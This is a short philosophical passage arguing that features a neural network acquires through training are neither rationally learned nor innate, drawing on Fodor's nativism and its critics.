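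The claim that acquisition is not a rational process is partly right. Many representations develop in ways their contents do not explain, which Shea calls the "grain of truth" in Fodor's nativism. A weight update is not an inference from what a network's features mean, so if only such inferences count as learning, networks do not learn their features. That would not make the features innate, because, as Fodor himself insisted, a concept that is not learned need not be innate. Successful training can meet the weaker standard of rationality that Margolis and Laurence suggest, which requires only that a process reliably produce concepts that fit the environment.

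A fixed space of weights gives the least support to the claim that the concepts were there all along. It contains every feature the network could learn, but only in the sense Rey calls semantic expressive power, and in the same sense it contains all the features the network will never learn. By 2008 Fodor himself had moved away from the claim and, according to Margolis and Laurence, thought there might be no innate concepts at all. Showing that a particular feature existed before training would require evidence about the network's actual initial weights, such as the single-token latents that researchers found at step 0.
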